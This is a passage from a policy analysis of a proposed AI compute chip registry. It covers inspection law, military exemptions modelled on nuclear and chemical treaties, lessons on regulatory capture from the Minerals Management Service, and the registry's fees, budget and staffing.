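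Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure declared chips don't leave. But a warrant for a two-day visit wouldn't cover a camera that stays for years. The registry would need a facility agreement or a separate legal requirement that the data center accept cameras, and it should point the cameras at the doors rather than the screens.

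Checking what the chips are doing would be much more intrusive than counting them. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, rerunning part of a declared workload in another data center that both sides trust. This would involve a company's code and perhaps its customers' data. If Congress gives inspectors that power at all, it should do so separately, so that a legal challenge to it could not stop the count.

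### Demanding reports without entering

The government needs much less justification to demand a report than to enter a building. A law can require companies to file reports on a fixed date. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld such a duty for American banks, which had to report large cash transactions. For anything not in the report, the registry could use an administrative subpoena, a written demand for records that an official can issue without probable cause. The Justice Department counted about 335 federal administrative subpoena powers in 2002. A subpoena must be relevant and reasonably specific, and the company must be able to object before it faces a penalty.

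*Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984) shows that the power to demand records is separate from the power to enter and search. A labor inspector walked into the lobby of a North Dakota motel and served a subpoena for payroll records. The Supreme Court held that this required no warrant because the inspector had entered only a public area and searched nothing. A chip inspector could likewise serve a subpoena for inventory logs at a data center's front desk but could not use it to enter the server hall.

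The registry can also demand sales records from Nvidia or a reseller. The buyer may not know about the demand, and usually has no constitutional right to object because the records belong to the seller.

The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination would rarely help an operator. Companies don't have this right, and employees can't use theirs to withhold company records. An individual who owned 16 smuggled H100s would have a better case. In 1968 the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered gun, because registering it would have amounted to a confession. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration details against the owner for past or current violations, and the Court upheld the revised law in 1971. A chip registry should include similar protection for individuals. The penalty-free period for registering old chips would also help if it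 covered smuggling offenses.

Companies could also argue that a compulsory report violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. This objection is weak against a confidential report that lists chip models and serial numbers, which are facts about property. It becomes stronger if the report asks for opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A registry that asked operators to assess how dangerous their customers' AI projects were could face the same challenge.

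Promising to keep the registry's data confidential doesn't guarantee that courts will let it demand that data. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists, which the state had promised to keep private but had hardly used in its investigations. The registry should therefore be able to explain why it needs every item on its form, especially any customer names.

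The 1998 law lets administrative law judges, who work inside agencies, impose its civil fines, including those for not reporting. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud. A company accused of filing a false chip return could claim the same right, so Congress should also let the registry sue for fines in federal court.

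### Court review in Britain and the EU

British and EU law rely more on court review after an inspection than on court approval before it. Britain's nuclear safeguards inspectors carry standing warrants from their own regulator, and Parliament could give chip inspectors the same kind of warrant. An operator who thought a visit unlawful would normally have three months to ask the High Court to review it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects business premises to some extent, so a British law would need to set clear limits on the inspectors' powers.

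The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar approach in 2015, in a case about the Commission's competition inspections at the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. It ruled that the Commission didn't need a judge's approval in advance, because the company could get a full review afterward. National law may still require a judge's permission if the Commission wants police help to overcome resistance. The court also annulled two later inspections, because the Commission had told its inspectors about a second suspicion that the first inspection order didn't mention. The later inspections grew out of what those inspectors found. Chip inspectors in Europe would similarly have to stay within the scope of their order.

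The European approach makes it easier to surprise a small site, while the American one stops an improper visit before anyone sees a trade secret. Both mainly protect operators from too much inspection. If a registry run by a ministry that promotes AI never asked to enter a favored company's data centers, no judge would review a warrant application, and American courts usually won't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum number of visits a year, as it did for mines.

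## Military and intelligence computing outside a civilian registry

A civilian registry's inspectors would probably have no right to enter a military base or an intelligence agency's data center. Governments usually exempt some of their own holdings from the accounting systems they impose on companies. But a government can bar outsiders from a site and still count what is in it, as the United States does with the plutonium at its weapons plants.

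### What nuclear law leaves out

The NRC licenses a few kinds of Energy Department facilities, such as certain waste storage sites, but none of the plants that make nuclear weapons. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee those plants. Its staff can visit them and demand documents, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject after publicly explaining why.

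The plants' material still goes into the national ledger. In 1996 the Energy Department reported that it had 99.5 tonnes of plutonium in stock and could not find another 2.8 tonnes that, according to its records, should have existed. By the IAEA's standard of eight kilograms per bomb, the missing amount was enough for 350 bombs. Measurement errors and poor early records probably explain much of the gap.

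The United States also keeps its weapons work off the list of sites that IAEA inspectors may choose from. The 1977 agreement, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, excludes facilities with "direct national security significance" from the list and lets the US government remove a site at any time. If the IAEA is already inspecting the site, the government must normally give advance notice and state how much nuclear material is there, but it can skip the advance notice in "exceptional circumstances".

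The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in 2020 that more than 250 of the facilities it licensed had at some point been on the list of those eligible for IAEA inspection, and that the IAEA had inspected 12 of them since 1980. The US safeguards agreement with the IAEA was meant to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage, so it didn't need to cover much. An American offer to open some commercial data centers on the same terms would do little to reassure China about the rest.

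Countries without nuclear weapons have a narrower exemption. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the template for their safeguards agreements, lets them take material out of safeguards for military uses other than explosives. The drafters included the exemption to accommodate submarine reactors, according to FAS's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). The country must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, according to VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research center. Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, stresses that the exemption lasts only while the material is in military use. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

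Under paragraph 14, a country must also tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but the IAEA can't ask for classified details of how the military uses it. A chip registry would get similar information if a defense ministry reported one total for all its chips. There are no agreed criteria for which military uses qualify for the exemption. Philippe (2014) warns that the exemption limits the IAEA's ability to verify that a country isn't diverting material to weapons, and proposes a way to apply safeguards to submarine fuel.

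The most useful model is Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty. Euratom inspectors lose access to material intended for defense only once it is being specially processed for that purpose or, after processing, has been placed in a military establishment. Until then, the material stays in the ordinary accounts, even if it is known to be going to the navy. A chip registry could similarly track each chip until it arrived at an exempt site.

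Britain can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for national security reasons, but since 1998 it has promised to limit withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for explosives and to publish the details.

### Why chemical inspectors can enter military sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general exemption for the armed forces. Members had to declare all their chemical weapons, including those in army depots, and international inspectors checked that the members destroyed them. The United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons in July 2023 at an army depot in Kentucky.

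Armies still need small amounts of nerve agent to test masks and antidotes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for protective, medical and research purposes combined. Each country must make most of its supply at a single declared facility, which inspectors visit. A compute treaty could similarly cap the military chips it exempts.

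In a challenge inspection, inspectors can ask to see any place in a member country. The host can cover equipment, log off computers, and have the inspectors choose a random sample of rooms rather than see them all. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. The host has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let the inspectors inside the site. That is long enough to move thousands of chips, although the host must start recording the vehicles that leave within 12 hours.

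Governments could accept these terms because the convention bans chemical weapons for everyone, so no member has a lawful stockpile to protect. Armies would have many lawful uses for AI chips, so a compute treaty is more like the nuclear treaty. The chemical precedent would be stronger if the compute treaty banned certain training runs for everyone, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Their draft would also prohibit clusters above 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Read literally, it allows no unmonitored military data center.

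### Classified work in commercial data centers

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a company. A system that also has a civilian use remains covered. This exclusive-use test would be hard to apply to hardware, because the same chip can analyze satellite images for an army in the morning and run a customer's chatbot in the afternoon.

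US intelligence agencies and the Pentagon buy computing from the same companies that serve everyone else. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for secret and top-secret work. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI data centers for the US government, adding almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That is enough to power roughly 870,000 H100s, though part of it is for unclassified work. If a registry exempted everything a company built for the government, it could leave out a very large amount of computing.

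The national laboratories also do both classified and unclassified work. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, which has more than 44,000 AMD processors, simulates nuclear weapons on a classified network. A smaller machine at the same laboratory, Tuolumne, uses the same processors for unclassified research. The laboratory first used El Capitan for open science projects, then switched it to classified work without moving its chips.

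An exemption for whole sites would be even harder to limit. The Energy Department chose four sites to host private AI data centers, and one of them, Savannah River, processes tritium for nuclear weapons. A company's cluster there should not be exempt just because it shares a site with weapons work. The exemption should apply to chips in a named room or network, and the operator should have to report any change in the chips' status as a transfer, even if nobody touches the hardware.

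The electricity check for undeclared clusters would also make the military part of a mixed building hard to hide. If a data center with no other large equipment draws enough power for 20,000 H100s and its owner has registered 14,000, the classified hall probably holds about 6,000. The registry's keeper could use this estimate to check a declaration, but a foreign spy could calculate it too, so a defense ministry might insist on a separate meter or keep the building's total power use secret.

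### A false total for 60,000 chips

Suppose sales records show that a country has received 1,000,000 H100s. Companies have registered 900,000, and the defense ministry declares 60,000 as a single block that no outsider may inspect. That leaves 40,000 unaccounted for. Some may be in warehouses, some scrapped, and some in unregistered clusters.

The registry's keeper sees only the first column of this table. The other two show what the true position could be.

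| | As declared | Ministry overstates its block | Ministry understates its block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Registered by companies | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Actually in the military block | 60,000 | 35,000 | 90,000 |
| Actually somewhere else | 40,000 | 65,000 | 10,000 |

In the second column, the ministry has 35,000 chips and claims 60,000. The other 25,000 could be in a secret government laboratory or with a favored company, and the keeper would never look for them because they are recorded as the army's. At the training speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those 25,000 chips could perform the banned 10^24 operations in about 11 hours and reach 10^26 in just over six weeks.

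It is simpler for the ministry to understate how many chips it holds. If it has 90,000 and reports 60,000, officials can blame smugglers and careless resellers for the 30,000 that are unaccounted for.

The declaration is still useful because it reduces the number of unexplained chips from 100,000 to 40,000 and commits the ministry to a figure that can be checked against later purchases. If the ministry still declares 60,000 a year later, after suppliers have delivered another 20,000 to it, someone can ask what happened to the old ones. But even an accurate total would not show where the chips are or what they are used for. Dividing them among smaller sites might not prevent a large training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, and 60,000 chips would be enough for twelve such data centers.

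### Why a rival would start with the exempt chips

A foreign government can learn a fair amount about commercial data centers from satellite images, company accounts and the press. It can learn much less about military ones, where it would most expect a secret project. The government that signed the treaty also owns the exempt chips and decides who may see them. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced governments rather than companies as the main threat to a compute agreement.

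A cautious rival would therefore add the 40,000 unexplained chips to the 60,000 in the block and plan for a cluster of 100,000, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days. It would worry much less about a 1 percent error in the commercial figures, even though that would amount to 9,000 chips.

The dispute over AUKUS shows how this might happen. Under that pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines' fuel would be the first material any country has exempted under paragraph 14. In April 2025 China held a workshop in Vienna on the challenges it said AUKUS posed to safeguards. According to a document on the IAEA website, more than 80 people attended, including representatives of 33 member countries.

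Opponents also dispute the amount of uranium. A 2023 paper on the IAEA website put the submarines' fuel at about two tonnes or more of weapons-grade uranium. A later paper that the IAEA circulated put it at four tonnes, enough for 160 bombs. Neither figure is evidence that Australia intends to build a weapon, and it plans to receive the fuel inside sealed reactors that would be very hard to open secretly. China also has military reasons to oppose the submarines, apart from any concern about safeguards. A rival could exploit a block of chips exempt from the registry in the same way, and if the government refused to give any total, others could publish their own estimates.

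### Four ways to handle the block

A full exemption is the simplest choice, and it gives foreign spies nothing new to steal. It may be adequate for a registry meant only to catch smugglers. But it would let any operator with missing chips claim to have sent the chips to a classified customer, and the keeper couldn't check. Under a treaty, the rival in the example would again face 100,000 unexplained chips.

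The military gives up little secrecy by declaring a total, although some officers would object that even this reveals how much computing they can do. The main weakness of the declaration is that the ministry supplies the number. Nearly all chips start in civilian hands, so the keeper can largely avoid this problem by calculating the total from transfers, with the same balance it uses for a data center. The keeper would need the serial number of every chip that moved between civilian and military hands, but would not need to know which base it went to. The calculation fails if the ministry makes its own chips or buys them secretly through front companies. It also depends on a reliable figure for the opening stock, the only figure the keeper would have to take on trust.

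Cryptography could protect a fuller declaration. Philippe and two colleagues later proposed a method for nuclear warheads that would also suit chips. The ministry would combine each serial number with a secret random number, scramble the result irreversibly, and give the scrambled list to the registry. If a supposedly military chip later turned up in a private cluster, the ministry would have to reveal that entry or admit it had never listed the chip, because it could not change the list without the registry noticing. The method would catch some lies, but a list of real serial numbers doesn't prove that the chips are on a base.

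Military computing sites have to be inspected by someone, and a defense ministry would prefer to send its own staff. Britain's Ministry of Defence has an internal inspectorate for nuclear safety, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) explains that the inspectorate's standards largely mirror those of ONR, the civilian regulator, but that its authority comes from ministry policy instead of legislation. It can raise concerns with senior ministry officials, but it can't enforce its decisions as ONR can. A similar inspectorate for chips would have clearance to enter every hall, but it would answer to the department whose chip total it was checking, so a foreign government would have little reason to believe its findings.

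The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the defense regulator both oversee some British sites, often for the same equipment. The taskforce recommended merging the defense regulator into ONR as a "defence enclave", mainly to reduce duplication and share expertise. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers agreed to complete the merger by the end of 2028, with a firewall for national security. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) still described the merger as a commitment in September.

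Submarines would remain outside ordinary civilian rules after the merger. The taskforce wants the defense staff to keep regulating reactors in service without interference from civilian law, to withhold information critical to allies' defense from civilian oversight, and to keep the military's exemptions from legislation. A chip registry that copied all these terms would employ staff with security clearances but might not be allowed to see what they found. Its head should at least receive each site's chip count and be able to order a recount.

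Managed access by the civilian body itself would be more convincing. Cleared registry inspectors could count racks and scan serial numbers in a classified hall after its operator had covered the screens and disconnected the consoles. This would need explicit legal authority, since the warrants and consent rules for private buildings would not settle whether inspectors could enter a base. Scher and Thiergart also describe limits on how fast data can move between groups of chips. Inspectors could check these limits without reading any code. The chips could still run existing models, but training a large one would be much harder, so the limits would suit a treaty that banned such training.

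Defense officials would reasonably object that a civilian agency with a list of classified data centers would become a target for spies, and that a careless inspector could reveal a location. The registry could reduce the risk by leaving the records at the bases and collecting only the chip count. It could also shrink the exempt block by putting computers used for military payroll, weather forecasting and routine logistics on the ordinary register, since their chip counts don't need to be secret.

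A rival might still suspect the inspectors of covering for their own government. The most workable treaty would probably combine a capped block, a total calculated from transfers, and cleared inspectors from the civilian body. It would also allow foreign inspectors a few managed visits a year to exempt sites they choose. The hosts would hate those visits, but without them the rival would have to rely on its spies to find out whether the 60,000 chips were there.

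## Fees, staff and capture

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income and inspected their rigs. The Interior Department ran it from 1982 until 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. Interior then split the agency into three parts, and in July 2026 it recombined two of them.

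A 1978 law required MMS to develop offshore resources quickly while protecting people and the environment. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that political demand for revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had pushed MMS toward rapid development. The agency's budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or shrank over twenty years while deepwater production boomed. According to the commission's full report, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, MMS had from its creation a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling.

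Oil companies also influenced what MMS knew. The agency proposed to collect more data on offshore accidents but dropped the plan after the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses. The United States had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among comparable countries but the lowest reported rate of injuries, which the commission took as a sign that companies were leaving many injuries unreported. Similarly, if operators persuaded the keeper of a chip registry not to ask for serial numbers, the keeper would find fewer discrepancies and its record would look better.

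The commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around* (2011) quotes the commission's view that responsibility for the weak rules was "best not assigned to MMS alone". Industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger oversight. Separating the inspectors from the leasing staff would not have removed that pressure.

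### Gifts, job offers and overworked engineers

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General began investigating MMS's royalty-in-kind program in 2006. Under it, the government took its royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, then sold the oil and gas. Investigators found that about a third of the program's staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. These employees marketed oil and didn't inspect rigs, so the findings provide little evidence about safety.

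A second investigation, the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), examined claims that inspectors in the Lake Charles, Louisiana, office had taken gifts from the companies they inspected. A blog post, *government investigation of minerals* (2010), reproduces a finding that one inspector visited four of a company's platforms in June and July 2008 while negotiating a job there. The cover memo says all the conduct happened before 2007, so one of the dates must be wrong. Federal prosecutors declined the case.

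An informant also claimed that company employees filled in inspection forms in pencil and that MMS inspectors traced over the answers in ink. Investigators checked 556 files and found a few with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether anyone had falsified them. A registry could prevent this kind of dispute by having inspectors scan serial numbers with their own devices, which would record the time and place of each scan.

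The inspector general's broader evaluation, *A New Horizon* (2010), found that many of the agency's problems came from overwork. In the New Orleans district, requests to modify wells rose 71 percent between 2005 and 2009, and one engineer had a two-month backlog. Engineers on call at night approved changes without access to the company's technical drawings. The Pacific office had too little time to study the oil fields itself, so it relied on the operators' interpretations. The evaluation found no evidence that the workload had led to improper approvals, but it warned that tired engineers were more likely to make mistakes.

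### Three bodies, then two

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service on May 19, 2010, according to the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. By late 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety, and a separate office collected the money.

The commission wanted more separation than this. It recommended a safety agency with its own statute, inside Interior but independent of the rest of the department, and a technically qualified director with a term of five or six years. Congress never passed such a law. In 2016, after the separation, the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau's restructuring had still not resolved long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

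The split rested on a secretary's order, so a later secretary could undo it the same way. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, signed on July 10, 2026, merges the leasing and safety bureaus. Interior argues that the bureaus duplicated each other's management and computer systems, and that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed the companies rather than MMS's structure. Interior is right about the immediate causes of the blowout, but the order omits the commission's finding that mixing these jobs had weakened the regulator.

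The order keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. So even an administration that wants more drilling accepts that officials who regulate the rigs should not also collect the royalties. By the same reasoning, whoever collects the government's share of chip sales to China should not keep the chip registry.

The energy lawyer Jim Noe thinks the merger reflects a long-standing wish for efficiency, not pressure from oil companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026). But *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, reports that the lead investigator for the Deepwater Horizon commission called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thinks safety could still be a priority if Interior designs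 the new agency well. The *BOEM Leadership* page of Interior's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management lists separate deputy directors for leasing and for safety, but both answer to the same director.

It is too early to know how the merger will affect safety. The merged agency oversees nearly 1,300 offshore structures, and the department makes more than 12,000 inspections a year, or about nine per structure. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent, although Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says he wants more inspectors. If a smaller staff makes the same number of inspections, each visit will probably be shorter.

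### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of capture in 1971. A rule about an industry can be worth a lot to each company in it, so the companies spend money and effort to influence the rule. Each member of the public loses only a little when a rule favors the industry, and few notice. This imbalance would be severe for a chip registry, because hardly anyone outside the industry would know that the registry's keeper had decided to stop looking for 24 missing chips.

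Companies can gain influence over a regulator in several ways:

- **Revenue:** The regulator or its parent department depends on money that strict enforcement would reduce, as Interior did on lease sales.
- **Information:** The regulator relies on the industry to explain what is happening, as MMS's Pacific office did.
- **Careers:** Officials hope for a job with a company they inspect, or have just left one.
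- **Shared outlook:** Officials come to see problems as the industry does, without any bribe or promise. The Lake Charles memo says that inspectors and oil company employees there had often known one another since childhood.

None of these examples proves capture by itself. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. A critic should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately caused the change. The abandoned accident-reporting plan nearly meets this test, since companies objected and the public lost useful data, but the budget office may have honestly thought the plan too expensive. The gifts at Lake Charles don't meet it, because nobody showed that they changed the result of an inspection.

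Most of the recent ethics cases at Interior don't pass either. *Feds find Beaudreau violated prohibition on oil, gas stocks* (Yachnin, 2024) reports that Deputy Secretary Tommy Beaudreau joined a 2023 meeting on offshore well safety while holding about $10,000 of oil and gas stock. He broke the rules, but according to *Former Deputy Secretary Violated Ethics Laws* (Interior Department Office of Inspector General, 2024), his portfolio manager had bought the stock against his instructions and he reported it himself. *Interior official pays $31,500 over ethics violation findings* (Yachnin, 2026) reports that another former official, Casey Hammond, paid that amount to settle allegations that he violated conflict-of-interest rules after leaving the government.

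Other cases are only suspicions. In October 2025, Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee asked the inspector general to investigate Matthew Giacona, then acting head of the leasing bureau, because he appeared to be working on subjects he had lobbied on for an offshore industry association (*Natural Resources Democratic Leaders Demand Ethics Investigation into Suspected Ethics Violations*). He later became acting head of the merged agency, and left in September 2026 for Halliburton, which had cemented the well that blew out in 2010 (Washington Examiner, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton*). The move looks bad, but it doesn't show that he favored anyone while in office.

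An investigation can also clear an official. *Interior watchdog clears official over agency work involving his former oil industry employer* (Newhouse, 2026) reports one such result from September. The inspector general's office had itself come under scrutiny because a political appointee worked there, but its former leader said the outcome seemed legitimate.

A registry could collect better evidence by having a second team recount a random sample of sites without seeing the first team's results. If the recounts repeatedly found more missing chips than one inspector had reported, the registry would have reason to investigate that inspector for favoritism or carelessness. The registry should also publish how often it closes discrepancies without a visit, broken down by size of operator.

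### Who can squeeze the budget

Most regulators, including BIS and formerly MMS, get their money from the legislature each year. Companies can lobby the politicians who set these budgets, and a legislature can cut a budget much more quietly than it can repeal a law. The commission therefore wanted offshore oil companies to pay for their own regulation. At the time, inspection fees brought in about $10 million a year, roughly 3 percent of the agency's budget.

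The NRC already works largely this way. It has a budget of a little under $1 billion and fewer than 3,000 staff, and a 2019 law requires it to recover nearly all of that budget through fees, apart from some excluded activities. It charges applicants roughly $300 for each hour of review, with a lower rate for advanced reactors, and charges owners an annual fee of around $5 million for each operating power reactor. The companies can't refuse to pay, because they need their licenses. But Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and the 2019 law also capped the annual fee for reactors. Before that, when some reactors closed, the owners of the remaining ones had to pay more, which gave them a good reason to campaign for a smaller regulator.

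Drug companies have more say over the fees they pay. Since 1992 they have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and the fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. The fee program expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and how quickly it will review applications. The money let the FDA hire many more reviewers and end long delays, which helped patients as well as companies.

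The deadlines may have done harm. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed the data. A registry doesn't approve anything, so it has less to speed up, but operators who negotiated its fees could ask for fewer visits or longer notice in return.

New York is about to try fees for AI oversight under its RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most powerful AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed amendments in March that take effect on January 1, 2027, and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The amended act appears to let the department recover the cost of its AI work from large developers,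 much as it already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large, so a handful of companies would pay.

| Funding model | Who pays | Who can squeeze the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations (BIS) | Taxpayers | Congress and the White House |
| Cost recovery (NRC) | License holders and applicants | Congress, which sets the total |
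| Negotiated user fees (drug review) | Drug companies and taxpayers | Congress, and companies when the program comes up for renewal |
| State assessments (RAISE Act) | Large AI developers | The governor and state legislature, or a court if developers sue |

For a registry, the NRC's method is the best of these, provided Congress sets the total for several years at a time. The keeper could then lose a dispute with the industry and still have the money to employ its inspectors the following year.

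### A registry that costs $50 million a year

Suppose an American registry covers 10 million H100s at 4,000 sites. Four hundred of the sites are large, with at least 1,000 H100s, and the other 3,600 are small. Three inspectors spend five days on each large site every year, including travel and writing up the results. Two inspectors spend two days at each of 360 small sites, a random tenth of the total. Another 200 follow-up visits take six inspector-days each:

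(400 × 15) + (360 × 4) + (200 × 6) = 8,640 inspector-days

If each inspector can spend 160 days a year on visits, the registry needs 54 inspectors, or 60 to allow for vacancies and training. Each employee is assumed to cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, and the other figures below are also assumptions.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 60 inspectors | $15 million |
| 40 analysts, who match serial numbers, sales records and electricity data | $10 million |
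| 40 engineers, lawyers, managers and support staff | $10 million |
| Database and secure systems | $8 million |
| Travel for 960 visits | $4 million |
| Outside audits and recounts | $3 million |
| Total | $50 million |

That is about a fifth of BIS's budget and somewhat more than Japan spends on its Nuclear Material Control Center, which has a similar number of staff. Spread over all the chips, it comes to $5 per H100 a year, against a purchase price of about $31,000 in 2025. Spread equally over the sites, it comes to $12,500 each. The two methods would have very different effects:

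| Site | Levy per chip | Levy per site |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | $80 | $12,500 |
| 1,000 H100s | $5,000 | $12,500 |
| 100,000 H100s | $500,000 | $12,500 |

Under a flat charge per site, a university with 16 H100s would pay 2.5 percent of the hardware's price every year, which would give it a good reason not to register. The $5 annual charge per chip is too small to tempt anyone to hide chips, since hiding 1,000 would save only $5,000 a year. Congress could also exempt small sites. If those sites averaged 200 chips each, the rate for everyone else would rise from $5 to about $5.39. That increase seems worth accepting to remove an obstacle to registration at the sites that are hardest to find.

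A per-chip fee would make the registry depend on a few companies for most of its income, because they own most of the chips. If five companies held 80 percent of the chips, they would pay $40 million of the $50 million. One company with a quarter of the chips would pay $12.5 million, enough to employ 50 of the registry's 140 staff. If that company disputed its bill in court and withheld the money, the registry might have to stop hiring just when it most needed to inspect the company.

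The levy is trivial to such a company, so the company's leverage would come from the registry's dependence on the payment. Congress could remove most of that leverage by having the Treasury collect the money and pay the registry its full budget even if some companies had not paid. A reserve of one year's spending would also help. The law should fix the total levy rather than the rate per chip. Otherwise, the registry's income would rise with the number of chips, giving it a reason to want the industry to grow.

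### Hiring people who know the hardware

Offshore regulators struggled to recruit petroleum engineers because oil companies paid so much more. The inspector general's evaluation found that 80 percent of the Pacific office staff who approved permits could retire within about three years, taking more than 200 years of combined experience with them. The commission recommended salary scales like those of the NRC, which has more freedom than most agencies to set its own pay.

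The gap with AI companies is wider. Ordinary federal pay is capped at just under $200,000, while leading AI companies often offer experienced engineers more than $300,000 plus stock. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but well below what leading AI companies pay.

Hiring would be easier for a registry than for an institute that tests models, because most of the registry's staff would be auditors and data center technicians, whom the government can afford to hire. It would have to pay well for perhaps a dozen hardware security specialists who could detect altered inventory software. Even an extra $200,000 for each of 12 specialists would add only $2.4 million, less than 5 percent of the budget.

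The registry could also borrow specialists. An American program lets federal agencies take staff on loan from universities, nonprofits and government research centers, but not from companies. The national laboratories would be a good source because they run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Engineers on loan from AI companies would have more up-to-date knowledge, but one who plans to return to Microsoft should not see Amazon's network layout. That engineer could safely help write the conversion factors between chips, since the registry would publish those anyway.

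Federal law already limits what officials may do for a new employer. They can never represent it to the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. While negotiating for a job, officials must stay out of matters that affect the company, a rule the Lake Charles inspector seems to have broken. But these rules generally allow an inspector to start work at an inspected company the next day, as long as someone else represents the company to the government on cases the inspector handled.

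Bank supervisors have a stricter rule that would suit a registry better. A senior examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a particular bank may not take a paid job there for a year after leaving. Examiners who break the rule can be fined up to $250,000. Such a rule could deter good candidates by making them harder to hire later, but the registry could pay them for the waiting year. If six of its 60 inspectors left each year with salaries of $150,000, this would cost at most $900,000, under 2 percent of the budget. People arriving from a data center company should also wait a year or more before inspecting it. These waits would complement a Japanese-style ban on moving to the AI ministry.

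Rotation helps limit friendships between inspectors and site staff, which hiring rules can't prevent. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants full time and normally moves them after at most seven years. The registry's 60 inspectors would form 20 teams of three, each covering 20 large sites a year, so the registry could easily change the team at every site every two years. A new team would need time to learn the building, but the previous team's notes and the facility agreement would help it learn faster.

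Contractors are useful for opening servers and running the database. They may also sell services to the operators, who are likely to be much bigger customers than the registry. Contractors should have to disclose those clients and be barred from working at their sites. Civil servants should choose which racks to open and decide when to close a discrepancy. Otherwise the count could be left to a company that hopes to win the operator's next maintenance contract, even if the registry applies every rule in this section to its own staff.
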